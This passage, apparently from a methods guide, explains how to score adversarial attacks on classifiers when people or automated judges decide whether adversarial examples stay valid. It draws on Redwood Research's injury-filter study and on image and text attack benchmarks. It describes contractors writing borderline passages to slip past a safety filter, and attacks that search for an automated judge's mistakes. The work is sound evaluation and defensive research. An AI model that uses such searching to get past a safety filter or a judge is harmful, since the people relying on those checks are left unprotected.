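For the training data, labellers could answer "Yes", "No" or "Unsure", and the researchers treated "Unsure" as an injury. When votes were tied, they chose the more injurious label. These rules are sensible for training a cautious filter but less suitable for counting its failures, because they treat a doubtful passage as a proven mistake.

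For the test data, the form for ordinary passages lacked an "Unsure" option after a miscommunication with the company that supplied the labellers. The researchers then removed the option for adversarial passages to be consistent. They report that, as a result, people labelled many borderline adversarial passages "Yes". Each of these counted as a failure if the filter had accepted it.

The effect is easiest to see on the ordinary test passages, because there were so few failures. The researchers compared a baseline filter with three others, each trained on one more kind of adversarial passage. Together, the four filters missed only four distinct passages out of the 2,447 that people had labelled injurious. The researchers then judged each of the four themselves. They called one clearly injurious because it mentions a character who has died. Another implies that someone died in the past, which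 they considered only technically an injury. In a third, someone "didn't look so good" the last time they met, but he may have been drunk.

| Filter | Misses by the panel's labels | Misses that the researchers call clearly injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 |
| Adding hand-written passages | 3 | 1 |
| Adding automatic paraphrases | 2 | 1 |
| Adding tool-assisted rewrites | 2 | 0 |

Counting only the clear case cuts the failures by half or more and gives the last filter a perfect score. But the difference is a single passage, so neither column is a good basis for ranking the filters. The second column is also one-sided, because rechecking only the failures can lower the failure rate but not raise it. The researchers published second opinions on the misses but not on the thousands of passages the filters caught. Many of those may be equally borderline, and removing them would shrink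 the denominator.

For the adversarial passages, Ziegler and colleagues measured the average time people needed to produce one success, which rose from 13 minutes for the baseline to 26 minutes for the last filter. One researcher rated ten successes against each filter for how serious and how certain the injury was, without knowing which filter each had fooled. Passages that had fooled the better-trained filters tended to get lower ratings, so the time needed for a clear success may have risen by more than the published factor of two.

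The borderline passages are partly a result of the instructions. *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, a follow-up by Redwood Research, which ran the study, explains that the contractors had to get the filter's score as low as possible while keeping the passage injurious. They therefore went as close to the border as they could. The filter also had clear failures. After the paper came out, a member of the team took about 40 minutes to find a passage in which a character dies instantly and which the filter classified as non-injurious.

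Redwood Research suggests counting only vividly described injuries in future work. Panels would probably agree more often under that definition, but a filter that passes the test could still let through the message about snow. Before the attack, the policy's owner should decide whether that is acceptable, because narrowing the definition afterwards can exclude almost any failure.

A written policy also changes how to treat disagreement. When three people see a dog and two see a horse, the disagreement is itself the result. But when three labellers answer "No" and two answer "Yes" under a written rule, the two may have read the rule more carefully. The evaluator should have an experienced auditor apply the rule to such cases, as Ziegler and colleagues did. If the rule doesn't settle the case, the passage is ambiguous, and the auditor needs to be able to label it that way.

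### Whether a classifier can stand in for people

Having a robust classifier label the changed images would be faster than using a human panel. Reznik and colleagues tested whether such classifiers label images as people do. They took four ImageNet classifiers with high robust accuracy and generated images to which two of them assigned different classes with high confidence. People then chose between those two classes.

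Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on images designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The majority vote of the nine other people who saw the image matched each person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on images where all ten people agreed, the classifiers did no better than chance.

The two classifiers always disagree about an image, so every human vote matches exactly one of them, and the average over all four has to be 50%. One classifier could still have agreed with people much more often than the others. In the researchers' simulation, a classifier that shared people's judgement would have scored 85.5–87.9%, but all four scored close to 50%.

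A fairer test of a substitute judge uses classifiers that had no part in making the images. Reznik and colleagues ran 17 such classifiers from the RobustBench leaderboard, and these matched people's choices 60.7% to 73.2% of the time. On average, they agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust of the 17 did not agree with people noticeably more often, so using the top-ranked classifier as the judge wouldn't help.

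These images were all selected because robust classifiers disagree on them, so voters would probably agree more often on ordinary altered photographs. But successful attacks are also selected for confusing a classifier, so an evaluator shouldn't expect much more agreement on those.

Language models are more promising, especially for text, because they can read the same instructions as a human panel. But in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, GPT-4 recovered the original labels of attacked CIFAR-10 images less often than the human raters did, so evaluators have to measure a language model's errors too.

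### Correcting for a judge's known errors

An imperfect judge can still give a good estimate of how many examples are valid if the evaluator knows how often it errs in each direction. Let *s* be the share of valid examples that the judge accepts as valid, and *e* the share of invalid examples that it wrongly accepts. If the true share of valid examples is *v*, the judge will accept a share

*a* = *s* · *v* + *e* · (1 − *v*).

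Solving for *v* gives

*v* = (*a* − *e*) / (*s* − *e*).

Suppose a language model accepts 700 of 1,000 successful examples as valid. To measure its errors, the evaluator tests it on 100 examples that people have judged valid and 100 that they have judged invalid. The model accepts 90 of the valid examples and 30 of the invalid ones. The corrected share of valid examples is (0.70 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 66.7%.

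That's close to the uncorrected 70%, but only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. The 700 accepted examples include about 100 invalid ones, and the model rejected about 67 valid ones. If it had accepted 450 examples, the same formula would give 25%, so the uncorrected 45% would be 20 points too high. Overall accuracy isn't enough to make this correction, because it doesn't show how the errors divide between valid and invalid examples.

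The estimate of 66.7% is also uncertain by about 9 or 10 percentage points either way, because each error rate is based on only 100 examples. If people had labelled 200 random examples and the evaluator had ignored the model, the uncertainty would have been about 6.5 points. It would fall to about 5.5 points if people labelled 100 of the examples that the model accepted and 100 of those it rejected. In the invented case, they would confirm about 86% of the first group and 22% of the second. Weighting these rates by the size of each group gives 0.7 × 86% + 0.3 × 22%, which is again about 67%.

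So a judge with known error rates saves work mainly when the evaluator can reuse it without new human labels. This requires stable error rates and a reasonably large gap between *s* and *e*. A judge that agreed with people 67% of the time on both valid and invalid examples, like the average robust classifier on the contested images, would have a gap of only 0.34, and dividing by this gap roughly triples any error in *a*.

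For example, the last version of the injury filter caught all but two of the 2,447 injurious passages in the ordinary test but also flagged 24.5% of the harmless ones, so it flagged about 26.3% of all passages. The correction is (26.3% − 24.5%) / (99.9% − 24.5%), which gives the true share of injurious passages, 2.4%. It has to give the right answer here because the error rates were measured on the same passages. But Ziegler and colleagues give a range of 24.2% to 24.8% for the false alarm rate, and even this small uncertainty means the corrected share could be anywhere from about 2% to almost 3%.

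The error rates also depend on who wrote the passages. The filter missed fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary injurious passages, but it missed every successful adversarial passage that people wrote against it, because the form accepted a passage only if the filter did. A separate judge won't fail this completely, but its errors can vary from one attack to another, as GPT-4o's did when it rated edited images for SCOOTER. The evaluator therefore has to measure *s* and *e* again for each attack, or at least check them on a small sample.

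### When the attack can search for the judge's mistakes

An automated judge is least reliable when an attack produces many versions of each input and stops at the first one the judge accepts. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 2% of failed attempts. After 50 failed attempts, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%, if the errors are independent. An attack that really succeeds on 10% of inputs would then appear to succeed on about 67%. The inflation would probably be smaller in practice, because a judge often makes the same mistake on similar versions. Even so, a judge that is wrong on 2% of random attempts would be wrong on a much larger share of the versions the attack keeps.

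Ziegler and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to find adversarial passages automatically. They had no automatic way to obtain true labels, so they rewarded a program for passages on which two filters with somewhat different training gave very different answers. Often the mistaken filter was the one reporting an injury, so the search had found a false alarm instead of the missed injury the researchers wanted. They also explain that a language model can't easily solve the problem, because if it could label passages more accurately than the best available filter, researchers could extract that ability and use it as a better filter.

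A judge that's too slow or expensive to run on every input in normal use can still be better than the filter. But the evaluator has to measure the judge's errors on the versions the attack finally submits, using a sample of those versions labeled by people. If the attack reports only a few dozen successes, it's simpler to have people label all of them.

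## Turning verdicts into an attack success rate

After a panel judges an attack's successes, the evaluator has to decide how to score the invalid ones. This choice can change the published success rate by several percentage points.

An attack runs on *N* inputs and succeeds on *S* of them by the usual calculation. The panel judges *V* of these successes valid, *L* label-changed and *A* ambiguous, so *S* = *V* + *L* + *A*. If the *N* inputs are only those that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, *S*/*N* is the attack success rate. If they are the whole test set, *S*/*N* is the *robust error*, which is 100% minus the robust accuracy.

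In the CIFAR-10 study by Bartoldson and colleagues, the classifier failed on 2,629 of 10,000 attacked images. Based on raters' answers, 1,902 of these images were valid and 727 were invalid. For about 284 of the invalid images, most raters chose the same new label as the classifier. Suppose these are the label-changed images and the other 443 are ambiguous.

### Four ways to score an invalid example

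| Rule | Formula | Robust error | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original label | *S* / *N* | 26.29% | 73.71% |
| Drop invalid examples | *V* / (*N* − *L* − *A*) | 20.51% | 79.49% |
| Count them as failed attacks | *V* / *N* | 19.02% | 80.98% |
| Use the new label where it is clear | (*V* + *W*) / (*N* − *A*) | 19.90% | 80.10% |

*W* is the number of changed inputs that clearly have a new label but that the classifier labels as something else. It is zero here because the classifier gave each of the 284 images the same label that most people did.

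Keeping the original label takes little work and gives comparable scores, but it counts all 727 invalid images as errors, including the 284 on which the classifier and most people agree.

Dropping the invalid images avoids scoring pictures that no longer fit their label. Bartoldson and colleagues chose this rule to express robustness as a fraction of human performance. They estimate that an average person would score at most 90.46% on all the attacked images and 96.46% on the valid ones. Dividing the classifier's accuracy by these estimates gives 81.5% of human performance with the invalid images and 82.4% without them. Removing the images therefore raises the classifier's accuracy by almost six percentage points, but raises its accuracy relative to people by only 0.9 points.

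Dropping the 727 images gives the same attack success rate as assuming that the classifier would fail on 20.51% of them, about 149, if the attack had to keep their labels. That number is probably too low, because the classifier has already failed on all 727 under a less constrained attack.

Another problem is that the denominator depends on the classifier. A second classifier with the same 1,902 valid failures but only 200 invalid ones would have a robust error of 1,902 / 9,800, or 19.41%, against 20.51% for the first. The evaluator would rank the second classifier as more robust, although people confirmed the same number of mistakes for both.

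Counting invalid examples as failed attacks keeps the denominator fixed and limits the numerator to errors that people have confirmed. The resulting 19.02% is a lower bound, because an image whose adversarial example was invalid may still have a valid one. Suppose an attack changes a photograph of a horse by 8/255 and people now see a dog. The classifier may have switched to "dog" at 4/255, when people still saw a horse. An evaluator could look for such cases by shrinking the change in steps and asking people to label the smallest version that still fools the classifier.

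This rule also makes a classifier look robust when the attack is bad. If a program covered every picture with noise until nobody could recognise anything, the robust error would be 0%.

Using the new label comes closest to the error-region definition. The classifier is scored as correct if it follows a label that has clearly changed and as wrong if it keeps the old one. The 19.90% is uncertain because some of the 443 supposedly ambiguous images may have a clear new label that the classifier also missed. If all 443 were like this, the robust error would be 23.45%.

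### The images that nobody inspected

All of these figures assume that the 7,371 images on which the classifier was still correct are valid. Nobody has checked.

Suppose that 5% of the correctly classified images, about 369, are invalid too. Dropping these as well leaves 7,002 correct outputs on 8,904 valid images, so robust accuracy is 78.6% instead of 79.49%. If the share were 27.7%, the same as among the failures, accuracy would fall back to 73.71%, because removing the same share of both groups leaves the ratio unchanged. Inspecting only the failures can raise the accuracy but never lower it.

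The result is worse if people clearly assign the 369 images to new classes. The classifier still outputs the original labels, so each image is a case of over-robustness. Under the new-label rule, *W* becomes 369 and the robust error rises from 19.90% to 23.8%.

A small sample can rule out the worst cases. If people label 200 randomly chosen images from the 7,371 and find no invalid ones, the invalid share is probably below 1.5%. Robust accuracy on valid images would then be at least 79.2%, close enough to 79.49% for most purposes.

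### Reporting a range

An evaluator who doesn't want to guess what would have happened to the invalid images can report both extremes:

*V* / *N* ≤ valid robust error ≤ *S* / *N*.

The attack success rate against the CIFAR-10 classifier ranges from 19.02%, if none of the 727 photographs has a valid adversarial example within the limit, to 26.29%, if all of them do.

If the panel's verdicts are right, the lower end of the range holds against every attacker, because a stronger attack can't undo a confirmed mistake. The upper end covers only the images this attack broke. Another attack might also break some of the other 7,371, which would push the error above 26.29%. So the classifier's robust accuracy is at most 80.98%, but it could be below 73.71%.

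Converting the range into an attack success rate also requires the number of unaltered images the classifier labelled correctly, which was 9,368. The attack made it misclassify 1,997 of these, a raw success rate of 21.3%. The classifier had already mislabelled the other 632 failures before the attack. If all 727 invalid images are among the 1,997, there are 1,270 valid successes, or 13.6%. If as many as possible are among the 632, there are 1,902 valid successes, or 20.3%. An evaluator can avoid this extra uncertainty by recording the classifier's output before the attack next to each verdict.

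A seven-point range may be too wide to rank leading classifiers, which often differ by less. The evaluator then has to learn more about the invalid images or leave the ranking undecided.

### Weighting each error by the votes

All the rules so far turn a panel's votes into a single verdict. The evaluator can use the votes directly instead. Let *p*ᵢ(*k*) be the share of annotators who give class *k* to the changed version of input *i*. The error on that input is the share who reject the classifier's output:

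vote-weighted error = the average over *i* of 1 − *p*ᵢ(*f*(*x*ᵢ′)).

Suppose six of ten annotators call a picture a cat, four call it a dog, and the classifier outputs "dog". The error is 0.6. A majority rule would count a full error, and a rule requiring 70% agreement would call the picture ambiguous and leave it out. The best possible answer is "cat", which four people reject, so even a perfect classifier would have an error of 0.4 here. The evaluator should report this minimum too:

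lowest possible error = the average over *i* of 1 − the largest *p*ᵢ(*k*).

In the example, the classifier's avoidable error is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If all ten people had answered "can't tell", both numbers would be 1 and the avoidable error would be zero, which seems right for a picture that nobody can label.

For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the published averages narrow the vote-weighted error to a range. On average, each of the three people rejected the classifier's output by choosing the original label for about 1,675 of the 2,629 failures. If people would always agree with the classifier on the other 7,371 images, the error is at least 16.75%. It is at most about 24.4%, because at least two of the three people agreed with the classifier on each of the 284 label-changed images.

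The main advantage of this rule is that no single vote can move an example from "valid" to "ambiguous". However, it requires many votes, because the evaluator also needs them for inputs where the attack failed. Ten votes on each CIFAR-10 test image would mean 100,000 votes, so in practice the evaluator would use a random sample of all the attacked inputs.

Careless answers also look the same as real doubt. *STABLEVAL* (2026), a method for scoring AI systems when judges disagree, estimates each judge's strictness, leniency and reliability, so the evaluator doesn't have to treat every vote as equally informative.

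The formula ignores any uncertainty a classifier reports, so a classifier that gives "cat" a probability of 60% gets the same score as one that gives it 99%. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues that forcing each case into one label biases an evaluation against classifiers that express uncertainty. It recommends versions of standard measures that accept probabilities as labels.

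### When different annotators might have voted differently

The six votes for "cat" come from a sample of ten people, and ten others might have split five to five or preferred "dog". *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) introduces a way to include this uncertainty in the score.

To compute *uncertainty-adjusted accuracy*, the evaluator uses a statistical model to turn the votes on each image into many sets of class shares compatible with those votes. The *certainty* of a label is the proportion of these sets in which it has the largest share. Uncertainty-adjusted accuracy is the average certainty of the classifier's outputs across all images.

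One of their models draws the shares from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of proportions. With weights of 6 for "cat" and 4 for "dog", "cat" leads in about 75% of the sets, so answering "dog" has an error of about 0.75, compared with 0.6 under the vote-weighted rule.

If 100 people had voted and split 60 to 40, "cat" would lead in about 98% of the sets. The uncertainty-adjusted error would rise to 0.98, while the vote-weighted error would still be 0.6. More votes make it more certain which label is most popular, but the image is still just as ambiguous. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest comparing sets of likely labels for cases that remain ambiguous however many annotators vote.

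They applied the method to photographs of skin conditions, with no attack involved. The classifiers had to choose among 419 conditions, and several dermatologists gave each case a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The usual evaluation combines these lists into a single correct answer. A classifier can name three conditions and scores a point if one of them matches that answer.

In one case, six dermatologists mostly favoured haemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, or melanoma, a dangerous cancer. The first classifier's three suggestions included haemangioma but not melanoma, while the second's included both. Under one statistical model, the first classifier's suggestions contained the leading diagnosis in 70% of the sampled sets, and the second's did in all of them. Under another model, the figures were 52% and 99%. If the usual evaluation had used haemangioma as the correct diagnosis,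 both classifiers would have received full marks.

The leading diagnosis was clearly uncertain in at least a quarter of the cases. A classifier's overall accuracy could vary by up to 4% depending on which sampled diagnoses the researchers treated as correct, and the single-answer evaluation usually overestimated accuracy. The ranking of the four classifiers changed when the researchers compared whole sets of likely conditions instead of only the most likely one.

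The evaluator has to choose how much to trust the annotators, and less trust lowers both certainty and accuracy. Stutz and colleagues say the right setting is generally unclear, so they report results for a range of settings. Reporting a range is sensible for attacked inputs too, especially since an attack may confuse some annotators more than others.

### Auditing a sample of successes

Large evaluations produce too many successes for people to label them all. The evaluator can draw a random sample, find the share that is valid, and multiply:

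valid attack success rate ≈ raw success rate × share of sampled successes that are valid.

Suppose an attack succeeds on 3,000 of 5,000 inputs, a raw rate of 60%. People label 200 of the 3,000 and judge 140 valid, or 70%. The estimated valid rate is 0.60 × 0.70 = 42%.

With *r* for the raw rate, *v* for the valid share and *m* for the sample size, a 95% interval is approximately

*r* × (*v* ± 1.96 × √(*v*(1 − *v*) / *m*)).

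In the example, the valid share lies between about 64% and 76%, so the valid success rate lies between roughly 38% and 46%. Halving the width of this interval would take 800 labels. The interval accounts only for random sampling error, so a panel that consistently misjudges examples in one direction will shift the whole interval.

The estimate counts invalid successes as failed attacks, so it has the same weakness as that rule. The evaluator can instead exclude them from the denominator. Here, an estimated 900 of the 3,000 successes are invalid, so excluding them from the 5,000 inputs gives 2,100 / 4,100, or 51%. This is nine points higher than the 42% from counting them as failures, so the evaluator has to state which rule they used.

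If the evaluation covers several attacks, each needs its own sample. Asthana and colleagues drew 30 successful texts for every combination of attack, classifier and dataset in their benchmark. If two thirds of the 30 are valid, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points, which is too wide to judge one combination. Pooling the samples narrows the margin, but the pooled share gives a combination with few successes as much weight as one with many. To estimate the valid share across the whole benchmark, the evaluator should average the combinations' shares, weighting each by its number of successes.

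### How validity can reverse a ranking

An attack may have a high raw success rate because it changes the true labels of more inputs. If one attack succeeds on 90% of inputs but only 40% of its successes are valid, its valid rate is 36%. Another attack that succeeds on 50% of inputs, with 90% of its successes valid, has a valid rate of 45%. An evaluator who compared only the raw rates would wrongly choose the first attack to test a classifier.

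Something similar happened in a real comparison. In *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) trained a paraphrasing language model to fool a sentiment classifier. They compared it with the same model before this training and with an attack that replaces words using a language model's suggestions. The table shows their results on short pieces of financial news. The last column is the product of the other two.

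| Attack | Raw success | Label kept, according to people | Valid success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained paraphraser | 88.1% | 59% | 52.0% |
| Word replacement | 91.2% | 50% | 45.6% |
| Untrained paraphraser | 11.3% | 100% | 11.3% |

Word replacement has the highest raw rate, but the trained paraphraser has the highest valid rate. This change in ranking could be due to chance, because the human check was small and Roth and colleagues describe 59% and 50% as roughly similar.

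The 52.0% may also be too low. The trained paraphraser produced 48 versions of each text, and about 28 of them fooled the classifier while passing the automatic checks. If one of those is invalid, another may be valid, so an evaluator who counts an input as broken when any version is valid needs to check more than one version per input. The word-replacement attack queried the classifier about 1,331 times per text but returned only one version, so there was no other version to check if that one was invalid.

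A comparison like this works only if it applies the same definition of validity to both attacks. Roth and colleagues point out that published label-keeping rates vary with the instructions, the annotators and the dataset, and that there are no agreed standard settings.

The choice of what to rate can matter even more. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) had people rate individual word replacements, and counted an attack as valid only if every replacement kept the meaning. This rule is strict for texts with many changes. If each replacement has an independent 50% chance of being acceptable, a text with five replacements has a 3% chance of passing. When each replacement needed an average rating of 5, about 4% of TextFooler's successes and about 1% of BAE's were valid.

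In the study that asked people for the sentiment of whole film reviews, 93% of TextFooler's successes kept their label. An attack with a raw rate of 90% would then have a valid rate of about 84% if validity is judged by whether the label is preserved, and under 4% by the strict standard, which measures whether the meaning is preserved.

### When people write the attacks

Some benchmarks have people invent the inputs. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, describe a website where people write examples to fool a model while watching its answers, and other people then check the examples that succeed. Their score is the *validated model error rate*:

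vMER = model errors that people have confirmed / all examples that people wrote.

This rule counts an invalid example as a failed attempt. The rates in the first four tasks ranged from 33.24% for natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) to 43.90% for hate speech.

Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, report both claimed and confirmed errors. Workers asked 75,669 questions about photographs and claimed that the model had answered 33,074 of them wrongly, or 43.71%. For each claim, two other people judged whether the answer was wrong and whether the photograph contained what was needed to answer the question, and a third settled disagreements. This left 28,522 confirmed errors, a vMER of 37.69%. Dropping the 4,552 rejected claims from the denominator as well would give 40.1%.

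Even some of the confirmed errors were unclear. The researchers later collected ten new answers to each question and scored the same model against them. It got 10.33% on the test questions, although people had already confirmed that all its answers were wrong. The task's metric gives credit for an answer that enough of the ten people also gave, so some of the new annotators must have agreed with the model. Its accuracy was about 0.1% on the test questions where all ten people agreed.

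A vMER is calculated per attempt, while an attack success rate is calculated per input attacked. If a program tries 1,000 versions of a sentence and one valid version fools the classifier, the attack has succeeded on that sentence, but only 0.1% of its attempts have. The two rates also differ when the attacker is a person. If each question has a 37.69% chance of revealing a confirmed error, someone who asks four independent questions about a photograph will find at least one error about 85% of the time.

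The rate also depends on who is attacking. Kiela and colleagues expected language experts to fool models much more often than ordinary crowd workers do. They warn against comparing rates across tasks, because the interfaces and models differ. Their hate-speech task also used trained analysts, which could partly explain its higher rate.

Published rates for the same task may use different denominators. Sheng and colleagues cite a validated rate of 9.52% for Adversarial NLI, while Kiela and colleagues report 33.24% over four rounds, the first three of which came from that dataset. One extra round seems unlikely to explain the gap, so the two figures probably count different sets of attempts.

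vMER can still be useful when the model and the rules stay the same. *longhorns at DADC 2022* (2022) describes a contest in which every team submitted 100 questions and the highest vMER won. A sample of 100 has a margin of almost 10 percentage points either way for a team near 50%, so small differences between teams mean little. *Models in the Loop* (2021) also reports the median time that people needed for each confirmed error, and paid its workers a bonus only for errors that others had confirmed. Such a bonus gives people a reason to avoid invalid examples in the first place.

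### Filtering afterwards or requiring validity during the search

An attack usually stops at the first version of an input that fools the classifier. If a check afterwards rejects that version, the evaluator records a failure, even though the next version might have passed. Applying the check during the search lets the attack continue until it finds a version that fools the classifier and passes the check, or runs out of attempts. This gives a better estimate of how many inputs have a valid adversarial example.

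People are too slow to judge every version, so the check inside the search has to be automatic. Morris and colleagues used similarity thresholds and a grammar checker for this. From 9,595 film-review sentences, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples with its original thresholds and 825 with the strict ones. Applying the strict thresholds to the finished 7,382 would probably have left fewer than 825, because the search could not have replaced the rejected examples.

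A low success rate under a strict automatic check may only mean that the check rejects many valid examples, while a looser check lets the attack exploit its gaps. Roth and colleagues rewarded their paraphraser only when a text passed several checks, in which models tested whether it contradicted the original, had a similar meaning, and was acceptably grammatical. During training, the paraphraser still learned to cut sentences short and to add words like "nonetheless" at the end, so the researchers added checks against both. Even then, people found that 41% of the sampled successes from the finished attack had lost their original label. All the attacks compared had to pass the same checks, and the word-replacement attack did worse.

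It seems best to use automatic checks during the search and then have people audit the results. If they reject many examples, the evaluator can run the attack again on those inputs before counting those inputs as failures. In the earlier example, the panel rejected 60 of 200 successes. If a second run on these 60 inputs produces 30 valid examples, the valid share rises from 70% to 85%, and the valid success rate from 42% to 51%. This requires at most 60 more judgements. The evaluator should fix the number of reruns in advance, because with enough tries the panel will eventually accept an invalid example by mistake.

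### What to report

A reader can recompute the score under a different rule only if the evaluator publishes the counts behind it. A report should state:

- who or what decides the true label, and which definition of success the score uses;
- how the evaluator chose the starting inputs, and how many of them the classifier labelled correctly before the attack;
- the perturbation set, the number of attempts per input, and every automatic check with its threshold, including whether it ran during the search or afterwards;
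- the raw success rate with original labels, for comparison with other work;
- the numbers of valid, label-changed and ambiguous examples, and how often the classifier gave the new label;
- the question and answer options, the number of votes, the consensus rule, and the share of unaltered inputs that the same panel rejected;
- the size of any sample, how the evaluator drew it, and the interval around the result;
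- whether anyone inspected inputs on which the attack failed.

The individual votes and the changed inputs should go with the report if it's safe to release them. For the audited attack, before any reruns, the main result could read as follows:

"The attack changed the classifier's output on 3,000 of the 5,000 inputs that the classifier had labelled correctly (60%). People confirmed the original label for 140 of 200 randomly chosen successes. Counting invalid successes as failed attacks, we estimate a success rate of 42% (95% interval 38% to 46%). The true rate could be higher, because we did not search for another valid example when people rejected the first one. We did not inspect the 2,000 inputs on which the attack failed."
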